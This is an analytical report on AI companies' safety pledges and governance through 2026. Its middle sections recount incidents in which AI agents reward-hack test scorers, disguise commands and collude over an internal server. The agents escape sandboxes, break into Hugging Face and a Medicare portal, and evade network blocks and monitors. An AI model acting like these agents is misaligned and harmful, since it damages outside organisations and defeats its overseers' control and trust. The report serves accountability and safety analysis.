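OpenAI and other companies promised at the White House to test their models before release, but they didn't say for how long. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, which relied on Financial Times reporting, said that by April 2025 OpenAI was giving some testers only days, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One tester called the change "reckless", and some of the company's researchers said that OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons.

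OpenAI replied that it was still putting safety first, using automated tools and tests on nearly finished models. Automation can save time, and a small update may need less work than a new generation. But testing a nearly finished model has a weakness, because customers receive a slightly different version from the one tested. The pledge required so little that OpenAI could shorten the tests this much without breaking it.

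Some companies have also delayed or skipped safety reports. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March 2025 but published its safety documentation about three weeks later, saying the first version had been experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Both companies relied on labels they had chosen themselves. An experimental model that thousands of people can use carries much the same risks as a finished one, so the duty to publish should begin when outsiders get access, whatever the company calls the release.

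These lapses are from an earlier period, and OpenAI published Astra's system card on the day of release. The lapses are still useful evidence because they happened under ordinary commercial pressure, before the incidents of 2026 made safety a daily news story.

### Google and Anthropic under pressure from the Pentagon

Military work allows an unusually direct comparison because the same customer put pressure on two companies. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once barred military uses of their models, and that all four gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic kept two limits, on autonomous weapons and on surveillance within the United States. When the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, the company refused and lost the contract.

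This is probably the clearest case of a company paying to keep its word, but it also shows how narrow such a promise can be. Interviewers later pressed Amodei about his company's possible role in a strike in the war with Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. He conceded that he didn't know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines, because a human had made the final decision. A company can refuse to sign a contract, but if it can't see how a customer uses its model, it will struggle to tell whether the customer respects the limits that remain.

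Google made a classified AI deal with the Pentagon, announced in April 2026. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner describes trying to prevent it from inside the company. He says that senior managers insisted Google wouldn't give in, that Google then quietly signed, and that Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind, maintained that the company's AI principles hadn't changed. Google had removed its ban on weapons and certain kinds of surveillance from those principles in February 2025, so Hassabis's statement could be true of the text since then. Turner opposed the deal and is describing his own experience. Google says it reviews public-sector contracts against its AI principles and acceptable use rules, but reviewing contracts against the principles offers less protection now that the ban is gone.

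The deal led indirectly to another dispute that autumn. In November, Wiblin listed Google DeepMind, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, among the companies that had just had a serious scandal. He most likely meant the dispute over a clause in some British employees' contracts that barred them for life from criticizing Google. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that two researchers who had resigned over military work drew attention to the clause on October 21. One of them, Andreas Kirsch, said he had raised the matter through a formal disclosure in September and that nothing had changed.

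Google responded faster to publicity. On October 30, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. A few days later, Google announced that contracts for new hires no longer included the restriction on former employees. It did not change existing contracts or say whether it would. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* quotes the company's claim that it had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility."

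That claim is hard to reconcile with a lifetime ban on criticism. Amending the old contracts would cost Google very little money, and employees asked for that. A promise not to use a clause is weaker than removing it, because a later executive can withdraw the promise.

### Restraint in the autumn of 2026

But in several cases, companies have held back a model that they could have trained or sold. On September 28, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its own researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, and the company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorized behavior.

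OpenAI's framework did not obviously require it to shelve the model. None of the framework's capability thresholds concerns a tendency to exceed instructions, although it does require safeguards against misbehavior by a High-capability model. So OpenAI seems to have done more than its promises strictly required, at some cost to itself. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* notes that the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November 19. Customers therefore waited at most about seven weeks longer than planned, which limited the cost. The length of the delay matters less than whether the new model stays within its instructions more reliably than the one OpenAI shelved.

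On September 30, Google also withheld Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being and limited who could use it, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Limiting access reduces the number of people who could misuse a model, but does less to reduce the risks of training the model or using it inside Google.

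On November 30, Anthropic announced that it was postponing pretraining of its next frontier model. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, and stressed that no incident had prompted the decision.

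According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), more than 100 technical employees also moved from teams that advance the company's models to projects such as alignment. This may have been the more expensive part, because few people can do such work, and while they work on alignment they aren't making the next model more capable.

Anthropic also introduced a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Business Standard reported that Amodei called this an initial measure to slow recursive self-improvement, and that the company regards it as an experiment. Anthropic can still use the model for other work, and it presumably decides which models count as advancing the frontier. The wait is also less than a quarter of the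 60 to 90 days that Amodei had suggested for the industry. The fixed length is a strength, because someone with access to the company's records could check whether researchers had used the model too early.

The cost of the training delay is hard to estimate. Anthropic's current products stayed on sale, and the company had raised $81 billion eleven days earlier in the largest initial public offering on record. Only Anthropic knew when it had planned to begin, so outsiders cannot verify the November date. Even so, the decision is better evidence than a delayed release, because it slowed work on the company's next source of income. OpenAI had also acknowledged a competitive disadvantage when it paused most training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after an internal model got around its security controls.

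None of these companies was simply keeping an old pledge. Anthropic's delay came closest, because it gave safeguards time to catch up with capability, as the 2023 policy had required. But by November 2026 Anthropic was free to choose whether to wait, and for how long.

### What the AI Safety Index measures

The Future of Life Institute publishes the most systematic comparison of the companies. Its summer 2026 index compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI systems that could match or exceed people), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Staff gathered public evidence up to June 3 and sent each company a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

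Seven outside experts then graded the companies. Each expert graded only domains that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get each company's overall score. The scale follows American university grades, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance |
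|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | C- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Small differences in score mean little. OpenAI has fallen from a C+ to a C since the previous edition, but its score was only 0.02 below the mark for a C+. The institute also added two indicators, on serious incidents and on military use, so part of any decline may be due to harder questions. The gap between the top three and xAI is much too large to explain this way. Reviewers found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, which makes its thresholds "effectively non-binding."

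The index has a more basic limitation as evidence of whether companies keep their promises, because the institute can't verify what they report and has to assume it is true. It couldn't assess how well they protect model weights because they disclose so little about it. The index's evidence also predates the Hugging Face break-in, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's delay.

The grades also depend on the panel's views. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalizes companies that, like Mistral, publish their model weights so that customers can add their own controls. Another panel might well have given higher grades, especially for existential safety. But it would have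 found it harder to dispute that four companies had weakened their pause pledges, since anyone can compare the old and new texts.

The index shows fairly plainly that two companies that signed the Seoul commitments missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing a safety framework. Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu AI, still had not published one when the institute collected its evidence, some 16 months after the deadline. The institute was also still urging Mistral to publish a full framework.

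Most other independent work also focuses on documents. The research nonprofit SaferAI, whose indicators the institute borrowed, rates the quality of published frameworks. These ratings can show whether a company has written a good rule, but checking whether the company followed it in a particular case requires internal records that neither organization has.

### Learning or retreat?

Defenders of the revisions can argue that the companies are learning. Nobody had written such a policy before 2023, so some early rules were bound to be wrong. A company would be negligent if it never changed its framework while its models went from answering questions to running their own hacking operations. Many changes have also made the rules stricter. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment, and OpenAI has extended its monitoring to all of Astra's agentic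 uses.

The institute's reviewers argue that companies are changing the standards they set for themselves, and that this has "undermined safety frameworks across the board." On this reading, a company makes a demanding promise while the danger is remote, gets credit for it, and withdraws the promise when it is about to become expensive to keep.

Either description can fit different parts of the same document, so it makes more sense to judge each change separately, starting with the company's stated reason. If tests showed that a safeguard didn't work, or that a danger was smaller than feared, the company has learned something about risk. If the reason is that competitors won't follow, it has learned about its market instead, which may be a sound reason to change a policy. But it means the company could not afford its original promise, and the danger that prompted the promise is still there.

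A rule change made when no model is near the threshold deserves more trust than one made when the next model may cross it. Changes also deserve more trust if the company tightens its rules about as often as it loosens them, including when strictness is expensive. A company that drops a rule should replace it with something that applies in the same situation. Anthropic replaced its pause pledge with published goals and grades for its own progress. These may well be informative, but Anthropic can miss a goal and continue training.

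By these standards, the changes to monitoring and testing look mostly like learning, while those to the pause pledges look mostly like retreat. Four companies loosened the same kind of promise as their models became much more dangerous, some explicitly citing competitors. Anthropic's argument about measurement is a partial exception, but it would more readily justify a clearer threshold or a wider safety margin than a pledge that depends on the company's lead.

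Companies could make it much easier to judge whether they keep these promises by publishing, with each new model, what the previous version of their safety policy would have required and explaining any difference. The public could then see whether a revision had spared the company a pointless delay, which it would have every reason to show, or had let it train a model that the old rule would have stopped.

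OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in autumn 2026, which is evidence against the harshest version of the retreat argument, that a company released from its promise never slows down. But the known delays lasted weeks, and each company chose when its own would end. The evidence would be much stronger if a company accepted a delay long enough to lose its lead, under a rule it had written before it knew which model the rule would stop.

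## Did safeguards match the risks inside the companies in 2026?

The most detailed evidence concerns OpenAI, which published a long technical report on the worst incident. The company's pauses in August and September 2026 came after its agents broke into other organizations' systems. The safeguards around those agents were much weaker than the ones around the products it sold. By late September, OpenAI could notice trouble far sooner than in July but was still slow to stop it.

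### More agents than people can watch

On July 8, OpenAI began a round of hacking tests that launched tens of thousands of agents, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to write to one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. METR counted these from records that OpenAI supplied. It left much of the reading to AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable," because the more than one thousand transcripts were each extremely long.

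Since that round of tests, OpenAI has searched its old logs for other misbehavior, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that billions of agent runs are under review. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI says the search covers around 50 petabytes of data, uses about 7,000 specialized chips and costs more than $500,000 a day. These figures come from OpenAI, and nobody outside the company has confirmed them. OpenAI's employees also use agents for everyday coding.

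If one run in a million went badly wrong, a billion runs would produce a thousand incidents. People can't review that many runs, so software has to do most of the monitoring, and a person usually gets involved only after an alarm. The incidents of 2026 therefore tested whether the alarms worked and whether anyone acted on them.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI runs its hacking tests with some safeguards switched off, so in the summer of 2026 it relied on a sandbox to contain the agents. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software from an internal server.

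According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run left a note on that server on May 12, asking other agents for a missing file. Others found the note and began to leave their own. By May 26, agents had used the server to reach the internet, and around then an OpenAI team noticed the notes and the forbidden access. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff who responded traced it to a hacking test and saw that agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

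A week later the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI discovered that the agents had given themselves administrator powers. It rebuilt the server and resumed testing on July 7. The leaders handling the crash did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Agents were back on the internet within about a day. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

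Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. On July 19 an alert led OpenAI to agents that were by then attacking its own systems. Staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had left behind and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already done so, which was how OpenAI learned who was behind the intrusion. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

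*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The decision of June 27 is the most troubling, because the staff on duty had found the right explanation two weeks before the attack and still let the test continue. A better alarm would have helped only if someone also knew that agents talking to each other was a reason to stop.

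### The Medicare portal and the incident of September 20

In June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines in Australia. After one health agency's site denied it non-public data, the agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It read aggregate figures and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. The task required searching the live internet, so the only real barriers were the website's defenses and the model's tendency to stop when denied access.

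OpenAI found the break-in by August 12, while reviewing old logs. It did not tell the Australian government until September 10, when it wrote to a mailbox meant for tips from the public. OpenAI explained that it was "validating and investigating the facts," according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company should have given notice much sooner, even with partial information.

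The company emailed its incident report to the wrong inbox, so it couldn't assume that the right people knew. The government lost time too. Nobody at the responsible agency read the email for almost 36 hours, staff took five days to confirm the flaw, and the prime minister's office heard about it after nine days.

OpenAI had new safeguards in place by September 20, when an agent that should have been working offline during a training run got past the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot to help identify the author of a blog post. The harm was trivial, but the incident was a fairly direct test of the rules OpenAI had announced less than a month earlier.

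Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the two main assumptions in OpenAI's safety case for the training: that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but the second held that day. The monitor raised an alert after about 15 minutes, and a person began to look into it three minutes later. However, the automatic shutdown failed, and staff were confused about whether the run should have stopped. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) emphasizes that the run continued for another two and a half hours.

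If this alert was severe enough for OpenAI's new 30-minute rule to apply, staff overran by two hours.

### How long detection and disclosure took

The table uses Australian dates for the Medicare case, because the agent acted on June 19 in Australia, when it was still June 18 in the United States. For Hugging Face, the count starts on July 11, when agents first got into its production systems.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Training run |
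|---|---|---|---|
| Event | July 11–13 | June 19 | September 20 |
| OpenAI detected it | July 19 | By August 12 | September 20 |
| Affected party learned of it from OpenAI | July 20 | September 10 | Not applicable |
| OpenAI or a government made it public | July 21 | September 24 | By September 26 |
| Event to detection | 8 days | 54 days | About 15 minutes |
| Event to publication | 10 days | 97 days | At most 6 days |
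| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | OpenAI, in old logs | OpenAI's monitor |
| Control assumed to work | Sealed test environment | The model's restraint | Internet block and monitoring |

In the Medicare case, OpenAI told the affected agency 29 days after finding the break-in. Delays of that kind are the easiest to shorten because doing so requires no new technology. The Hugging Face figure depends heavily on where the count begins. The alert that led OpenAI to the attack came 68 days after the first note on the internal server.

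The drop from days to minutes is encouraging, but three incidents at one company can't establish a trend. Undetected incidents have no detection delay to measure, so the worst cases may be missing. Searching old logs also turns up incidents with long delays, so a company's average looks worse when it starts searching more thoroughly. The September 20 alert may also not be typical of the monitor's performance. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, OpenAI found similar cases that its system had rated as less serious than they were. In some alerts, the system had taken an agent's failure to get a useful answer as a sign that it had never got out.

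Readers also can't use the table to rank the companies. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured evaluations, at least three months after the first breach in April. Its head of safeguards later told the Australian inquiry that the company had found no cases involving Australian government websites. That finding is reassuring only if Anthropic searched as thoroughly as OpenAI did.

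*ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the Ukrainian regional news site bzh.life, reported that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three real companies during a hacking test in May. The article is weak evidence for the details, but reports of the same kind of failure at three companies make it hard to treat the Hugging Face attack as one firm's bad luck.

### Why the agents did it

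OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns in the behavior of the company's models. Agents cheated, kept going on tasks they couldn't solve, communicated through unapproved channels, and took on goals from one another. Researchers call the cheating reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers didn't intend.

The agents persisted because of the difficulty of the tasks and the long time some of them had to reason. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and some of those were probably impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, to find the limits of their ability. An agent that keeps working on an impossible task will eventually run out of legitimate things to try.

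Training had made the problem worse. In one run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, agents probed off-limits systems more often as training went on. Some of this cheating had earned them rewards, so training reinforced it. OpenAI discovered the increase only when it reviewed the records after the attack.

Some agents read the message board, recognized an attack on a real company and left without joining in. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's machines, then went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The model's training had produced some reluctance to take part in attacks, but a message from an unfamiliar agent could override it.

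OpenAI also blames its own safeguards. It had tested the models without the instructions and controls that surround ChatGPT. In later experiments, those safeguards could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning covered many training runs and most internal coding, but not these tests. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack. That may be right, but OpenAI made the calculation after studying the incident, and the alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

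METR and Redwood disagree with OpenAI about the agents' motives. OpenAI says a main motive was to look up solutions online, but the outside investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the automated scorer worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked across the whole test. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had found their answers, which OpenAI's scorer did not do. OpenAI agrees that this mistake kept many of them working on Hugging Face without improving their scores.

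If agents are only looking for the test answers, a company can hide those answers better. But if agents try to deceive whatever grades them, test results become less reliable, and every capability threshold in a safety framework depends on those results. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent disguised some of its commands, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors use. Both findings can be true if those logs are more complete than the transcripts METR examined.

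METR and Redwood's review covered the agents' behavior but not the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had set the period they could examine. The account of how OpenAI's staff missed the warnings therefore comes only from OpenAI.

In its technical report, OpenAI described the attack as an outlier caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events." The company has since informed more than 100 organizations about incidents involving misaligned agents. Many of its examples are minor, such as getting around a paywall or using an exposed password. It is plainly not unusual for agents to work around a refusal, although an attack on the scale of July's may well be rare.

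### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first shut down the test. It considered the main model's family too risky to run, and by July 23 it had reported that every workload using those models was off. On July 29 it found another version still running.

The two-week training pause in August followed, and OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment. In a report that Mowshowitz quotes, Sam Altman gave a broader reason for slowing down than a faulty sandbox, saying that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment."

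The lasting changes are more important than the pause. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It has put separate network barriers around the sandbox and the wider computing cluster, so one failure should not open a path to the internet. It is also writing clearer rules about which teams must respond to an alarm, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Those rules address the June 27 mistake most directly, because the staff involved had the facts but no clear instruction to stop.

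The monitoring relies partly on a model's written reasoning, a weakness that may grow. It also examines the model's actions, but the reasoning was especially helpful in July because the agents described their plans so openly. Astra's reasoning reveals less, and in a letter published by his office (2026), Senator Blumenthal criticized OpenAI for launching the model anyway. Monitoring more of Astra's work may not make up for learning less from each run.

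There is some direct evidence that the monitors help. OpenAI tested a new monitoring system by replaying a small set of situations in which another model, built for long tasks, had misbehaved. The system caught considerably more of the bad actions than were caught before, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be minor. These were all known cases, and misbehavior that nobody has seen yet is a harder test.

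After September 20, OpenAI blocked the agent's route to the internet at two independent points and stopped all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models while it checked the fix. It also abandoned the model involved. OpenAI said the model's training had already correctly penalized this behavior, but the agent did it anyway. This raises doubts about the August plan, which relied partly on better penalties and rewards.

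OpenAI's proposal to require a safety case before further frontier training addresses a different weakness. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments for deploying a system, whereas OpenAI would require one while it is still training the model. The September incident shows the benefit of writing down assumptions. Because OpenAI had done so, it could see at once that one had failed, and it stopped. The June 27 responders might have decided differently with a document stating that the test was acceptable only while the agents remained isolated.

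It also shows the limits of a safety case, whose reliability depends on how hard someone has tried to prove it wrong. The September safety case was wrong about a network OpenAI itself ran, and an agent found the gap before the company did.

### Voluntary disclosure and limited harm

In OpenAI's defense, it reported the Medicare break-in when it had no obvious prospect of being caught, and Kwon agreed at the inquiry that Australia might never have discovered it otherwise. The harm was also small compared with what people fear from these systems. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the Medicare incident "utterly unacceptable" but its impact "relatively minor," according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The Hugging Face attack did not affect OpenAI customers' data.

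Critics answer that outsiders or luck exposed the failures. The best example involves a dormant German wiki for software developers. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had made about 17,000 posts there, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company had regarded the posts as similar to misbehavior it had already reported. It also pointed out that the industry had no clear standard for such reports.

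The lack of a standard is a problem, but it is a poor excuse here, because the agents had taken over someone else's website and a company can tell the owner without an industry standard. OpenAI promised a framework for disclosing misalignment soon afterwards. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that "voluntary disclosure has its limits."

OpenAI reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute, also an outsider, found two unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol during a test in which the model looked for a way into a simulated network. The testers share some of the blame, because they had given the model live internet access without telling it exactly what it could do there.

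Chance played a part in the Hugging Face case as well. The agents triggered the July 19 alert by attacking OpenAI's own systems, separately from the break-in at Hugging Face. If they had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out, but it probably would have done so eventually, because Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server.

The critics are right about the wiki and largely right about Hugging Face, but wrong about Medicare and September 20, which OpenAI found by itself. The Medicare discovery still depended on the Hugging Face failure, because OpenAI began searching old logs after that attack.

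The argument from limited harm is weaker than the argument from disclosure. Agents had obtained administrator-level access to a group of Hugging Face's servers. METR found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, a week before an alert led OpenAI to discover it. OpenAI's safeguards did not end the attack. The damage stayed small largely because the agents were looking for clues about a test. Agents with the same access and a different aim could have done far more damage.

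### Figures worth publishing

The Decoder reported METR's list of what an investigation should establish, including which models took part, which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people and whether the planned repairs would fix the cause. Answers to these questions would explain a single incident. To judge whether safeguards are catching up, outsiders would also need the same few numbers from each company every quarter:

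- The share of agent runs under live monitoring, with training, testing and internal use counted separately. In July, OpenAI's coverage was high for internal coding and zero for the tests that went wrong, so a single average would have hidden the gap.
- The time from each serious event to detection, from detection to a complete stop, and from detection to the first message to anyone affected. Companies should give the slowest case as well as the typical one, and list discoveries from old logs separately.
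- The number of serious incidents per million runs, and who found each one: a live monitor, a later review or an outsider. The rate matters because a company that runs ten times as many agents may report more incidents even as each agent becomes safer.
- How often agents probe forbidden systems or contact each other without permission during training. OpenAI has already charted both for one run, and publishing the same charts for each new model would show whether training is making the habit better or worse.
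- The share of staged escapes that the monitors miss. The people who design these drills should not be the people who build the monitors.

Companies could improve some of these numbers by changing what they count as serious, so they would have to keep their definitions fixed or recalculate old figures after each change. Outsiders would also need to check a sample against the original logs. The gap would be closing if, while the number of agents kept growing, monitoring covered nearly every run, staff stopped serious incidents within the promised 30 minutes, and outsiders found fewer of them before the company did.

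## Who inside a company can stop a model?

OpenAI has a board committee that can halt the release of a model, and the committee has formally asked for a delay at least twice. At Anthropic, an independent trust can replace most of the board but can't block a particular model. Google, Meta and xAI leave the decision to executives, and founders hold most of the shareholder votes at these companies. No board or committee at any of the five companies is publicly known to have stopped a model against the chief executive's wishes.

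### OpenAI's safety committee

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and Sam Altman or someone he designates makes the decision. Until October 2025, any check on that decision came from OpenAI's own policies. OpenAI then accepted a list of conditions so that the attorneys general of California and Delaware would not object to its plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

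Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which governs the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models," even when the company's risk thresholds would permit the release. OpenAI also agreed to sign a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI can't end the memorandum without the attorney general's consent, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) quotes Robert Bartlett, a Stanford Law School professor, who thought the committee was meant to play a "pretty active role."

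The memorandum is less clear about training and testing, where the worst incidents of 2026 began. The committee oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models, so the approval right may well cover a training run. But the memorandum explicitly allows the committee to halt only a release. The contract's wording might settle the question, but OpenAI hasn't published it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, points out that outsiders therefore don't know which decisions count as matters of "safety and security."

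The best evidence that the committee uses its power is its chair Zico Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and on many other occasions had delayed a model by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back. The public doesn't know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee. The lack of resistance could mean that Altman respects the committee, or that it has never asked for anything very expensive. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was presumably more expensive than those delays, but the known objections came from OpenAI's researchers, not from the committee.

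The committee also depends on what other people tell it. Kolter can attend the company's board meetings and receives all the safety information the board gets. But the leaders who handled the July server crash didn't know about the agents' message board, so they couldn't have told any director about it. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the investigation. Not For Private Gain could not tell whether the committee had heard about the earlier escapes. It also found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, even though the committee's members are all part-time directors.

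### Two boards with mostly the same members

If Altman ignored the committee, the company's board could dismiss him. The Foundation's board appoints the company's directors and can remove them. But until September 2026, everyone on the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. If the Foundation's board had voted on whether to remove the company's directors for putting profit before safety, nearly every member would have been voting on their own job.

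Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Under the memorandum, directors who serve on both boards must be trained each year in their separate duties by the company's compliance chief and outside lawyers. Not For Private Gain raised another concern about David Vélez and Robin Vince, who recently joined both boards. Each runs a company that is a prominent OpenAI customer.

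The attorneys general had anticipated the overlap. The terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) required OpenAI to have, within a year, at least two Foundation directors who don't sit on the company's board, including the committee's chair. OpenAI met the deadline about a month early, in September 2026, when the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

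Kolter and Christiano can't outvote the others. They are more useful as observers, since they can follow the company's board discussions and have no obligations to its shareholders. A nonprofit board that shared no members with the company's board would be more independent but might learn about a risky model later. The present compromise would be more convincing if Kolter and Christiano had staff who could examine the company's records.

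The arrangement may also change. OpenAI is expected to sell shares to the public, and one critic told Fortune (2026) that if the company's structure lowered the share price, he wouldn't be surprised to see it ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. The memorandum does require 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to give up its sole right to appoint the company's directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original proposal but still objected to the restructuring itself.

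### What happened when OpenAI's board fired Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had more legal freedom to do this than most boards because its directors had no duty at the time to increase profits for shareholders. Altman had helped design OpenAI's structure to free them from that duty.

Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* describes a pressure campaign by Microsoft (OpenAI's main investor), venture capital firms and OpenAI's staff, many of whom held valuable shares. None of these groups had a vote on whether Altman stayed, but they wanted him back, and the board was responsible for a company that could hardly operate without them.

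An independent review later found that the directors had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, so the episode does not directly test whether a board can stop a dangerous model. Removing a popular chief executive is also much harder than holding back one product for a month. Employees who would revolt over a firing might accept a delay, particularly if the directors published test results that explained it. In 2023 the board gave staff little explanation beyond its charge about the chief executive's candor.

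Even so, the committee's power to stop a release depends partly on the board's power to dismiss the chief executive. He has less reason to obey the committee if he knows that the directors can't realistically dismiss him. The memorandum improves on the situation in 2023 because California's attorney general can now take OpenAI to court if it disregards the committee. Employees and investors can't remove the attorney general from the dispute. But a court case takes time, and a model that OpenAI has already released may do damage before the case is decided.

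### Anthropic's trust and its founders

During the crisis, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he assured them that it couldn't. By the time Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its board could, at least on paper, dismiss the chief executive over his objections.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share, called Class T, that lets it elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. The trustees can't run the company or fire anyone below the board, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that they can't directly dismiss the CEO, Dario Amodei. They also advise the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risk, and the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) reports that they receive advance notice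 of some important board actions.

If the trustees thought a new model was too dangerous to release, they could tell Amodei and the board. If nobody listened, they could replace their four directors with people who shared their view, and those four could outvote the other three to delay the model or dismiss Amodei. This would probably take weeks, because the trustees would have to find suitable directors, who would then need to understand the evidence. By contrast, OpenAI's committee only has to refuse to approve a release.

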